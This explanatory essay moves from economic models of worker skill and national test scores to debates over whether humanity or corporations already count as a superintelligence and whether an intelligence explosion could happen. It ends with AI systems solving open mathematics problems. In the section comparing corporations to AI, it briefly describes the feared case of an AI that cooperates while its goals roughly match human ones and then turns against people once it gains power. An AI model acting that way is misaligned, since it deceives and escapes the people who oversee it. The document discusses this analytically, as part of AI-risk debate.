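| All at 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Nine at 0.99 and one at 0.50 | 0.46 |

If a team's output depends on the product of its ten workers' skill scores, raising every score from 0.95 to 0.99 makes each worker only 4% better but increases the team's output by 51%. Replacing just one of the ten workers at 0.95 with a genius at 1 increases output by only 5%.

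The model also predicts that good workers will work together. Suppose four people with qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 form two pairs. If the good workers pair up, the total value is 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06. Mixed pairs produce only 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90, so a firm that already has one good worker can afford to pay the most for another. This is consistent with the tendency of firms that pay their engineers well to pay their secretaries well too. Long chains of tasks are also worthwhile only if each task is done reliably, which could be why most firms in poor countries are small.

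Even here, the average doesn't strictly determine output. Four workers at 0.7 have the same average as the four above, but they produce only 0.98. General competence matters most where firms can't choose their partners. A surgeon can pick a careful anaesthetist, but the operation also depends on the power station, the water supply and the customs office that clears the drugs.

According to *O-Ring Theory*, a crucial assumption is that several low-skill workers can't replace one high-skill worker. Real firms partly get around this by checking their workers' output. If an inspector corrects 80% of the mistakes after each task, workers who get 95% of tasks right perform like workers who get 99% right. Inspectors cost money, but good organisation can provide some of the reliability that comes from skill in Kremer's model.

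### Basic skills and top performers

In *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?*, Hanushek and Woessmann (2012) compared the economic growth of 50 countries from 1960 to 2000 with their pupils' scores on international mathematics and science tests. On their scale, the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is 500 and the standard deviation is 100. They counted pupils who scored at least 400 as having basic skills, such as converting dollars into euros at a given exchange rate, and those who scored at least 600 as top performers.

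They then estimated how well each share predicts growth, controlling for the other share and for income and years of schooling in 1960. Each coefficient is the predicted extra growth, in percentage points a year, when a share is 100% instead of zero.

| | Basic skills | Top performers |
|---|---|---|
| Median country | 86% of pupils | 5% of pupils |
| Lowest | 18% (Peru) | under 0.1% (Colombia and Morocco) |
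| Highest | 97% (Netherlands and Japan) | 22% (Taiwan) |
| Standard deviation between countries | 21.5 points | 5.4 points |
| Coefficient | 2.732 | 12.880 |
| Extra growth for 10 points more | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Extra growth for one standard deviation more | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Basic skills and top performance go with about the same extra growth when each rises by half a standard deviation, measured across countries. The gain is roughly 0.3 percentage points a year in both cases. Top performers seem to matter more than four times as much if you compare ten percentage points of each, but ten points is a much bigger step at the top. It is nearly two standard deviations of top performance and about half a standard deviation of basic skills. The median country would have to triple its share of top performers, from 5% to 15%, while its share with basic skills would go from 86% to 96%, which several countries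 have managed.

The two shares are also hard to separate because they usually rise together. Suppose a country averages 400, about the level of Latin America in these data, and its scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 100. If every pupil gains 25 points, the share with basic skills rises from 50% to 60% and the share of top performers from 2.3% to 4.0%. By the coefficients, the larger basic-skills share would add 0.27 percentage points to annual growth and the larger top share 0.22, even though every pupil improved by the same amount.

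In other versions of the analysis, top performers appear to matter somewhat more. When Hanushek and Woessmann also allowed for property rights, openness to trade, fertility and a tropical location, the coefficient for top performers fell only to 11.7, while the one for basic skills fell to 1.0, which is not distinguishable from zero. They suggest that basic education may work partly by improving a country's institutions, in which case allowing for institutions hides some of its effect. When they used the average score and the share of top performers together, both predicted growth.

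The top share made more difference in poorer countries. That suggests these countries use highly skilled people to adopt foreign techniques more than to invent new ones. Each share also appeared to help more when the other was high, which would make sense if engineers need workers who can read instructions, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

A top performer here is a pupil who reaches 600 points, as about 16% of pupils in an average OECD country would on a normal curve. This is a much broader group than the exceptional people whose deaths and migrations economists have studied. The results are therefore about having many capable engineers, managers and teachers, and provide very little evidence about geniuses.

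### Who subscribed to the *Encyclopédie*

Eighteenth-century France provides evidence that a much smaller elite can matter to prosperity. *Human Capital and Industrialization* (Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2015) uses a list of more than 7,000 subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, a collection of scientific and technical knowledge, in 193 cities. France had around 25 million people, so fewer than one in 3,000 subscribed. Cities with more subscribers per inhabitant tended to have scientific societies and famous scientists, and sent more innovations to the 1851 World's Fair.

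Squicciarini and Voigtländer found that subscriptions strongly predicted how fast cities grew once French industrialisation had begun. They got similar results when they measured development by soldiers' heights, disposable income or industrial activity. Literacy was higher in places that were already more developed, but it didn't predict growth.

Squicciarini and Voigtländer's *Knowledge elites, enlightenment and industrialisation* uses a model to explain why literacy and elite knowledge have different effects. Ordinary skills make workers more productive with existing techniques, while an educated elite keeps introducing better ones. Literacy therefore raises the level of income but not its growth. To check this mechanism, Squicciarini and Voigtländer combined data on British patents with a survey of French firms from the 1840s. The presence of local elites was associated with higher productivity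 in the industries where technology was changing. The historians Joel Mokyr and Hans-Joachim Voth, whom they quote, likewise credit the Industrial Revolution to a talented minority rather than to the abilities of typical workers.

Subscriptions are an imperfect measure of knowledge because the *Encyclopédie* was expensive, and a city with many subscribers may also have had more money to invest in factories. The link to innovative industries in particular is harder to explain by wealth alone. The result may not apply to modern economies. Someone could tend an early spinning machine without being able to read, but a worker in a chip factory or a hospital needs basic skills. That may be why literacy didn't predict growth in France, while basic skills did in most of the modern comparisons.

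### Garett Jones's *Hive Mind*

The economist Garett Jones made the best-known case for the average in his book *Hive Mind: How Your Nation's IQ Matters So Much More Than Your Own* (2015). He starts from the puzzle that higher test scores go with a much larger gain in income for a country than for a person. In the studies of American workers that Hanushek and Woessmann cite, people who score one standard deviation higher on a test earn about 10% to 19% more. A country whose average is one standard deviation higher grows about two percentage points a year faster, so after forty years it is more than twice as rich as it would otherwise have been.

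Jones thinks that most of the benefit of a person's ability goes to other people, and proposes several ways this could happen:

- **Saving.** People with higher scores tend to be more patient and save more. Their savings pay for machines and buildings that make other workers more productive too.
- **Cooperation.** In 2008 Jones compared experiments at American universities in which students repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or cheat. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100 points on their university's average SAT score.
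- **Politics.** Better-informed voters may choose better policies, which everyone then lives under.
- **Teamwork.** When tasks depend on each other, as in Kremer's model, a careful worker makes careful colleagues more valuable.
- **Imitation.** People pick up habits from those around them.

The teamwork argument needs an extra step, because it implies that a careless worker in a rich country should earn very little if one mistake can ruin the product. Collins (2013), in *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development*, introduces a paper in which Jones adds a second kind of work to Kremer's model. In this work, which Jones calls foolproof, two slow people can replace one fast one. In a country with many careful workers, the few careless ones can take foolproof jobs, such as cleaning offices or delivering parcels, for only slightly lower pay. If nearly everyone is careless, the country can't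 run complicated industries, and everyone is poor.

Most of these mechanisms are plausible, but evidence for each link doesn't show how much that link adds to a country's income. Students at a selective university differ from other students in much more than their SAT scores. Savings can cross borders, so money saved by patient people may finance factories in another country. Fred Thompson, who praised the book in the journal *Governance*, objected that many societies are segregated and that people can't imitate fellow citizens they never meet.

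### Do higher scores cause prosperity?

Another possible explanation for the gap between the individual and national effects is that something else makes countries both rich and good at tests. Prosperity also raises scores directly, through better food, healthcare and schools. Additional schooling raises IQ, and the Flynn effect accompanied a century of rising incomes. For this reason, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who liked Jones's book, doubted that its evidence settled whether higher scores cause prosperity or prosperity causes higher scores.

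A particular weakness of the growth data is that many of the tests took place near the end of the forty years of growth they are supposed to explain. Hanushek and Woessmann therefore repeated the analysis for 25 countries that had taken tests by 1984, using these scores to predict growth from 1980 to 2000, and found an even stronger relationship. They also found that growth tended to improve in rich countries whose scores had improved, but this result came from only 15 countries, and they had to assume that trends among pupils matched earlier trends among workers.

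Immigrants provide a cleaner test because they work in the same economy. Among people who moved to the United States after finishing school, those from higher-scoring countries earned more, by about 14% for each standard deviation between countries. For immigrants from the same countries who went to school in America, the home country's score made practically no difference to earnings. So the tests measure something useful that people learn at school. But 14% is about what workers gain from their own skill, and the study can't show the much larger benefits to others that Jones's argument requires.

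The results also depend heavily on a few East Asian countries that have high scores, strong export industries and other things in common. In 1960 the Asian countries in the data other than Japan were poorer on average than the three from sub-Saharan Africa, but they then grew by 4.5% a year. Without the ten East Asian countries, the extra growth for each standard deviation falls from 2.0 points to 1.3, which is still a lot.

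### The national IQ database

Many studies of IQ and prosperity have relied on estimates of countries' average IQs rather than on school tests, which aren't IQ tests. The psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen published these estimates in 2002, and Lynn and others later updated them. Researchers have criticised the samples behind them ever since. For some countries, the samples include too many children or people from rural areas to represent the population.

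Estimates of a country's average IQ depend heavily on the choice of samples. Lynn and Vanhanen put the average in sub-Saharan Africa below 70, a level that psychologists associate with intellectual disability. In 2010 Jelte Wicherts and his colleagues reviewed the published studies using explicit rules about which to include, and got about 82 on British norms. They said more research was needed on whether Western tests are biased for Africans, so their figure may be too low as well. Wicherts told Retraction Watch, in *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of 'fundamentally flawed' database*, that newer versions of Lynn and Vanhanen's database inherited many of the original flaws and that he wouldn't recommend using them in research until somebody validates them rigorously.

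Rebecca Sear, a psychology professor at Brunel University of London, goes further, saying the database has "absolutely no scientific merit whatsoever". In *The persistence of eugenics in mainstream journals highlights major gaps* (2023), she complained that ordinary journals, as well as fringe ones, kept publishing work based on it. By late 2025 she had listed 174 such studies and written to the editors of 18 journals.

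Several papers in this field have been retracted. Replication Index's *Statues are falling but intelligence researchers cling to their racist past* (2020) discusses a *Psychological Science* paper that its authors retracted because of problems with measuring national differences in IQ. Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a 'public health warning?'* (2024) reports that *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* retracted a 2010 paper on infectious disease and intelligence over "manifest problems in the data". In November 2025 *Cross-Cultural Research* retracted a 2023 paper that Sear had challenged. In December 2024 Elsevier, which publishes many of the journals involved, announced a review of its papers. About a year later it told Retraction Watch that this work was "nearing completion".

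The database still has defenders, including Warne (2022), but he accepts that it can't show why averages differ, and that schooling, unfamiliar test materials or faults in the testing could all be responsible. So it can't be used to explain a country's poverty by its people's ability, which is what people most often want to use it for.

These problems don't refute Jones's whole argument, because school tests show a similar link with growth and come from organised samples. But school tests also have gaps. Countries choose whether to take part, the tests miss children who have left school, and the growth analysis includes only three countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

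### Why a nation's average isn't the nation's score

A national average IQ, even if measured perfectly, would not show how well the nation solves problems together. Each person takes the test alone, so the average would be the same if nobody ever traded with, taught or argued with anyone else. The British teenagers had an average IQ of 100, but crowds of 14 scored about 115 just by voting.

Organisation can matter far more than that. After 1945, East and West Germany started with people who had gone to the same schools. By 1989 the average West German worker produced more than twice as much as the average East German, a gap that a test of individuals in 1945 could not have predicted.

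The average also leaves out the size of the population. Imagine a country of 5 million people where 20% are top performers, and a country of 500 million where 2% are. The small country has the higher average and can more easily staff every school and clinic with capable people. But the large one has ten times as many top performers to design a new aircraft or vaccine, which the small country can then buy.

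## Is humanity already a superintelligence?

A small country that buys a vaccine or an aircraft relies on designers, factories and research in many other countries. Much of the world's problem-solving is therefore the work of humanity as a whole, and some people argue that humanity already is a superintelligence. Their argument has three steps:

1. Humanity can do things that no single person can do.
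2. It can do this in many different fields.
3. A superintelligence needs nothing more.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step, since nobody could build an airliner alone. Whether the other two steps hold depends on what you compare humanity with and whether a superintelligence has to be a single mind.

### Chollet's and Weyl's versions

François Chollet came close to this argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In passages quoted in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he imagines a gifted person born 10,000 years ago. That person would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. Human brains have changed little since then, so most of what lets people build computers today must lie outside the brain. Chollet concludes that "our brains are modules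 in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". He thinks this system, civilisation, has long been improving itself and that no single machine could quickly get far ahead of it.

Glen Weyl, who thinks superintelligences have existed for thousands of years, gave a more practical example in his November 2025 talk. As the Harvard Gazette reports, he described kaizen, a system Japanese manufacturers used after the Second World War. Factories gave workers carefully chosen information about the rest of the production process, and the workers then found better ways to do their own step without each having to learn everything about making a car.

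Weyl also stressed common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", each person can see that the emperor is naked, but realises that everyone else sees it too only when a child laughs. A group can therefore fail to act on a fact that every member knows.

Weyl's idea of intelligence is broader than most. He looks mainly at whether a system monitors itself and responds to new information by some internal logic, and less at whether it completes a task as a person would. He compares superintelligence to James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, which treats living things and their environment as one self-regulating system. Humanity easily meets this standard, but a forest might too. The claim that humanity is already a superintelligence is more interesting if intelligence means solving problems, as most of the claim's critics understand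 it.

### What humanity does no better than one person

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most gifted people in nearly every field, from science to social skills. It could consist of many networked computers, and it needn't be conscious. But he excluded companies and the scientific community, because they aren't intellects and do much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, you can't have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

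Bostrom's definition requires humanity to do much better than its best member. Because humanity includes every person, it never has to do worse than that member, as long as it can find the right person for the task. But the scientific community couldn't meet the definition in conversation by sending its best talker, because a person doesn't talk any better when speaking for eight billion people. The same is true of comforting a friend. According to AISafety.info, an educational website, no number of people could program an operating system in one minute, or play great chess at one second per move.

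Whether humanity falls short in "many fields" depends on what counts as a field. Humanity beats the best individual in nearly all fields if they are subjects such as medicine, chemistry and engineering, but in almost none if they are tasks that must be finished within a minute. The second step of the argument is therefore true of large projects that people can divide among themselves and have years to complete.

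AISafety.info also says that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity. Nobody can test this, but if it is right, it is evidence against calling a company that employs only average physicists a superintelligence. It is not evidence against calling humanity one, because humanity included Einstein.

### A threshold that present humanity can't pass

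In his 2014 book, Bostrom set a stricter standard for groups, requiring a collective superintelligence to vastly outperform every present cognitive system, including every present group, across many very general fields. Humanity is one of those present systems, and it can't vastly outperform itself. The third step of the argument therefore fails by definition, however capable humanity is.

Bostrom wrote that today's humanity could count as approaching superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, the period that includes the last ice ages. His definition uses "the present" as its baseline, which he fixed as the early twenty-first century, so a much more capable humanity could qualify as a superintelligence in 2100.

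A superintelligence is usually defined as something that greatly outperforms a human in virtually all fields. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace, an AI researcher who led an online reading group on the book, objected that a machine would then have to beat individual people, while an organisation would have to beat every other organisation. A machine could therefore be a superintelligence while a more capable company was not. Grace thought the concept would be hard to use in an argument if it meant different levels of ability for different kinds of thing, or a level that changed. She added that if something special happens when an AI reaches a certain ability, we should at first expect something similar when an organisation reaches it.

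Rob Bensinger, another participant, agreed that humanity is clearly superintelligent relative to an individual. He thought that Bostrom's definitions were rough and that Bostrom was mainly interested in people building something outside humanity that can vastly outperform all of it. Walmart and South Korea are more capable than any living person, but neither is likely to become too capable for rival groups to beat any time soon. Bensinger thought an AI had to be compared with the people of its own time, so one built in 2100 that could outthink the humanity of 2014, but not the humanity of 2100, would not worry Bostrom much.

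This is a sensible answer if you want to know who will have power over whom. Accepting it also means accepting much of Grace's point, because "superintelligence" then describes a lead over rivals rather than an amount of ability. A chess champion can lose that kind of lead without playing any worse. Placing humanity on a scale requires a fixed comparison, such as one person given ten years, or humanity in the year 2000.

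### Three judges who contradict themselves

Bostrom's other reason for excluding companies was that they aren't intellects. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit examined when a group counts as an agent. An agent, in their sense, has goals and acts on its beliefs about the world to achieve them. It can make mistakes, but its beliefs have to fit together reasonably well. If it believes both that a bridge is safe and that it isn't, we can't predict whether it will cross.

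A group can fail this test even when every member passes it. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. Under the law, he does if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break it? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

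Each judge is consistent. But if the court decides every question by majority vote, it finds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he owes nothing.

Such contradictions are more likely in a large group. If every judge is equally likely to answer yes or no to each of the first two questions, independently, the majority votes of three judges contradict each other in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9%. As the number of judges grows, this approaches 25%. If 60% of a large population accepts each of two unrelated claims, only 36% accepts both, so majorities will nearly always accept each claim separately but reject the combination.

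Other methods besides majority voting have this problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of judgements if it allows members any consistent opinions, treats them all equally, and settles each question by the same rule from their answers to that question alone. A group has to give up one of these conditions. The court could vote on the first two questions and deduce the third, but it would then award damages although two of the three judges think it shouldn't. List and Pettit think a group with such a procedure can have views of its own, because you can't infer them from what most of its members believe.

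Courts, companies and governments have procedures of this kind, but humanity as a whole mostly doesn't. No body can decide what humanity believes about a question and then make everyone act on it, and at any given time some parts of humanity are fighting others. One exception was the campaign against smallpox, in which humanity had a goal, kept track of the facts and acted on them. The World Health Organization led the campaign, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in it during the Cold War, and the last natural case was in 1977.

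A group can solve many problems without being unified. People in dozens of countries help design and manufacture a smartphone while agreeing only on specifications and prices, and total demand in a market needn't behave like the demand of one rational person. So you can consider humanity enormously capable without thinking of it as a mind. Unity does matter if you want to predict what humanity will do, since a group with no settled goals may not use its ability for anything in particular.

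### Corporations as the AI we already have

Some writers think that companies already have the single-minded goals that people fear in AI. In late 2017 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in BuzzFeed that the real danger to civilisation is runaway capitalism. According to Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), his point was that hypothetical superintelligent AIs sound a lot like modern capitalism. An AI in a well-known thought experiment pursues paperclips and a company pursues money, and both ignore everything else that people value.

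Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* made a similar comparison earlier. It starts from the worry that an AI might be useful while its goal roughly matches ours, then act against us once it has enough power. It suggests that the pursuit of profit may have followed this course. For a long time, firms got rich by inventing things customers wanted, and then they found they could reshape the world to suit themselves. The essay's evidence is that Americans on the left and right agree that money has corrupted their politics, yet neither side seems able to do much about it.

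Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, thought the resemblance was a good point and extended it to evolution, which favours whatever reproduces, and politics, which favours whatever gets elected. In his view, capitalism is one of several processes that push hard towards a narrow goal. But he disliked the essay, and he answered in his title that the real superintelligent AI may just be an extremely smart computer.

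The wider comparison helps his side more than Chiang's. Evolution has pursued its "goal" for billions of years without being able to plan ahead, so persistence is not a sign of intelligence. Companies and imagined AIs resemble each other in what they aim for, which doesn't show how good either would be at getting it. Rivals, regulators and employees who can resign also limit what a company can do. If companies still do serious harm despite these limits, that is a reason to worry both about companies and about a faster, less dependent system with the same kind of goal. The political example is weak too, because many laws are hard to change even when nobody clever is defending them.

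### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

Chollet's argument is stronger because it is about ability. He reasoned that if people owe most of their intelligence to civilisation, then AIs will too, and they will improve only as fast as civilisation does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him point by point.

Yudkowsky first looked for the premise that Chollet needs, which is roughly that no single system can get much further on any problem than civilisation has. Chess computers were already a counterexample. The program AlphaGo Zero was a more striking one, because it learned the board game Go from scratch by playing against itself and within three days surpassed all human players, who could draw on thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky asked why the premise would hold for building an AI when it had failed for Go.

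Machines may have surpassed civilisation at Go because the game gives them fast feedback. Its rules fit on a page, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who won each one. Nobody can test a million versions of a new drug or a new government in three days. Go therefore shows that a machine can surpass civilisation in a field where it can practise quickly and often, but much of what civilisation does doesn't allow such practice.

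Yudkowsky also cited Kasparov's chess win against the World, which had thousands of times as much brain matter. He took it as a sign that human groups scale badly, probably because speech carries so little information between brains. The example is less clear than he suggests, because the World held a draw until move 54. Groups can also do more than work in parallel. A geologist, a geophysicist and a petroleum engineer may find oil together when any two of them would fail. But he was right that the World's thousands of players didn't give it anything close to a thousand players' worth of strength.

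Yudkowsky's favourite question was why Chollet's arguments wouldn't also apply to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's intelligence also depends on its body, its surroundings and its group, but that didn't stop humans, who are also primates, from becoming far more capable. He thinks all human brains have nearly the same design. Even the mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of roughly ordinary size. So we can't tell from the most brilliant people how much a mind with a different design could do.

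Chollet also claimed that brains had never been the bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousand times while their computers stayed the same, and guessed that progress might be 50 times faster. If researchers spend a share p of their time on work that faster thinking would speed up, and the rest on waiting, the gain is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/1000)

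A 50-fold gain requires p to be about 98%. That seems high for a field in which people wait days or weeks for experiments to finish, although Yudkowsky expected them to switch to smaller experiments. If p were 50%, the gain would be only about twofold, but that would still be enough to refute Chollet's claim.

They also disagreed about the historical record. Chollet thought that science had progressed at a roughly constant pace despite all its improvements, and that no real system keeps growing exponentially. Yudkowsky cited a graph of world GDP to refute the second claim, but he broadly agreed about recent science and blamed bureaucracy. Some of this disagreement comes from using different units. An economy that grows by 1.5% every year has a constant growth rate, yet it doubles about every 46 years.

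Chollet was right that most human know-how is stored outside any one brain. That doesn't mean a machine has to build up a comparable store slowly, because it can read ours. A newborn also starts with nothing and needs about twenty years to learn a small part of that store.

### Why organisations haven't improved themselves explosively

Many people who worry about AI expect an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that is better than people at designing machines designs a better one, which then designs an even better one, and so on. Grace pointed out that this argument isn't specific to software. Companies are also more capable than a person and try to improve themselves, so she asked why no company has had an intelligence explosion. She suspected good answers exist, but thought anyone who accepts the argument for AI should be able to give one.

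It helps to be precise about what an explosion requires. Suppose a company reorganises and becomes 10% more capable than it was, then uses its new ability to look for further improvements. If each gain is half as large as the one before, they come to 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and never add up to more than 20%. In general, if each gain is r times the last and r is below 1, the total is

first gain / (1 − r)

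An explosion can happen only if r is at least 1. Grace's question is then why r should be higher for a machine than for a company.

In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky argues that human brains can't hold all the knowledge humanity has produced and that every child has to start from scratch, whereas software can copy what another program knows. He also argues that a company can give people better tools and organize them better but can't redesign their brains, so its main component stays the same however good its management becomes. An AI that improves its own program, by contrast, changes the system that will look for the next improvement.

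Phil Goetz, who blamed poor organisation for the slow progress of science, gave a different answer in the reading group. If knowledge grew in proportion to the knowledge we already have, then

dk/dt = k, so k = C·eᵗ

where k is the amount of knowledge, t is time and C is its starting level. He thought this doesn't happen because attention is limited. N researchers can read only so many papers each, so the field's total reading grows in proportion to N, and most of that reading goes to a small number of famous papers. He also mentioned money. In his account, the share of GDP spent on science rose exponentially until about 1970 and then levelled off, after which science could only grow as fast as the economy. Limits like these might slow down a society of AIs too, although an AI can read much faster than a person.

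Bensinger considered an organisation that discovers a drug to make its staff cleverer, or a much better way to share information and filter out bad ideas. To pull far ahead of its competitors, it would have to keep the discovery secret or use it before they could copy it. Grace replied that whether an organisation will rapidly become much more capable is a separate question from whether others will keep up. Copying explains why one firm rarely leaves its rivals behind, but firms that copy every improvement from each other could still all become much more capable rapidly.

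Humanity may in fact have exploded, but slowly. At the growth rate Michael Kremer's data gives for the year 1, the world's population would have taken about 700 years or more to double, compared with only 35 years at the 1960 rate. To a hunter-gatherer, the last few centuries would look like an explosion. This particular feedback loop stopped when birth rates fell, before it reached any physical limit.

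The answer that brains stay the same seems the most convincing of these, because it points to a difference between companies and software, not just a general obstacle. It also implies that organisations needn't stay as they are. Bensinger noted that Walmart could become superintelligent in a trivial sense if powerful enough AIs joined it.

### AI and the world's mathematicians

In mathematics, people can now compare AI with an entire human community. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been solved. Thirty-two were solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Mathematicians solved at most 31 of these problems in those 34 years, so the recent rate is at least 70 times as high.

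Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the most famous of them, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

AI has vastly outperformed the mathematical community of the early twenty-first century at solving open problems. That community is a present-day collective in Bostrom's sense, so his 2014 threshold can be met in at least this one field, even though present humanity by definition can't pass it. But the threshold covers many very general fields, and mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof. Mathematicians also chose these problems and built the theories in which they make sense, so solving them is only part of the subject.

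The answer also depends on whether theorems proved by AI systems count as humanity's achievement. If the systems are tools of civilisation, as Chollet sees them, then humanity in 2026 has vastly outperformed the humanity of 2000 in mathematics and has itself started to pass the threshold. If they are a rival outside humanity, which is how Bensinger understood Bostrom's concern, then humanity has fallen behind in a field where it used to have no competitors.

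The count doesn't show which kind of superiority is responsible. A laboratory could get 32 solutions with better minds than any mathematician's, with ordinary minds that work faster, or with a very large number of ordinary minds. OpenAI's release on 6 October 2026 gives some clues, because it came with information about how the company produced the results.

An unreleased model solved or made substantial progress on 372 open problems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), almost all the results came from one agent working from a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that each result took about three hours of computing on average, which rules out swarms of 10,000 agents like those behind some earlier results. They very roughly estimate that each result took 1 million to 20 million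 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces.

That makes "more minds" a poor explanation for a typical result, but speed could still explain a good deal. At three quarters of a word per token, the estimate comes to between 750,000 and 15 million words. Someone talking at 150 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need between two weeks and ten months to say that much, while the model produced it in an afternoon. But mathematicians had worked on some of the problems for decades, so several months of ordinary thought shouldn't have been enough. One important exception to the three-hour average is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI says did not come from its standard procedure.

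The kind of result is another clue. Looking for a counterexample, a single case that disproves a general claim, often means trying a great many possibilities, which should suit a fast but unimaginative machine. Yet only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. djbinder found a similar share among AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, and a slightly higher share, a quarter, among human results over the past decade.

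The model's successes came from many attempts. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, and it made no progress worth reporting on more than 90% of them. A large group of good mathematicians would also solve some if each worked on a different problem for months, and people would remember the successes.

The model also had a huge amount of human work to draw on. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He found the trick, and two papers that rely on it, in the model's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. He called the solutions deeply creative. Seeing that one idea fits two distant problems may require a better mind, but an ordinary good mind might also see it after reading nearly everything,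 which no person has time to do.

Researchers would have to hold the amount of thinking fixed to tell these explanations apart. They could give the model and a group of mathematicians the same unsolved problems, the same papers and the same total number of words to think in, and compare how many problems each solved. Even then, if only the model solved a problem, the people might have solved it with more time. A million failed attempts would not show that they couldn't, because that many failures would also be expected if a person's chance of success on each attempt was one in a billion.
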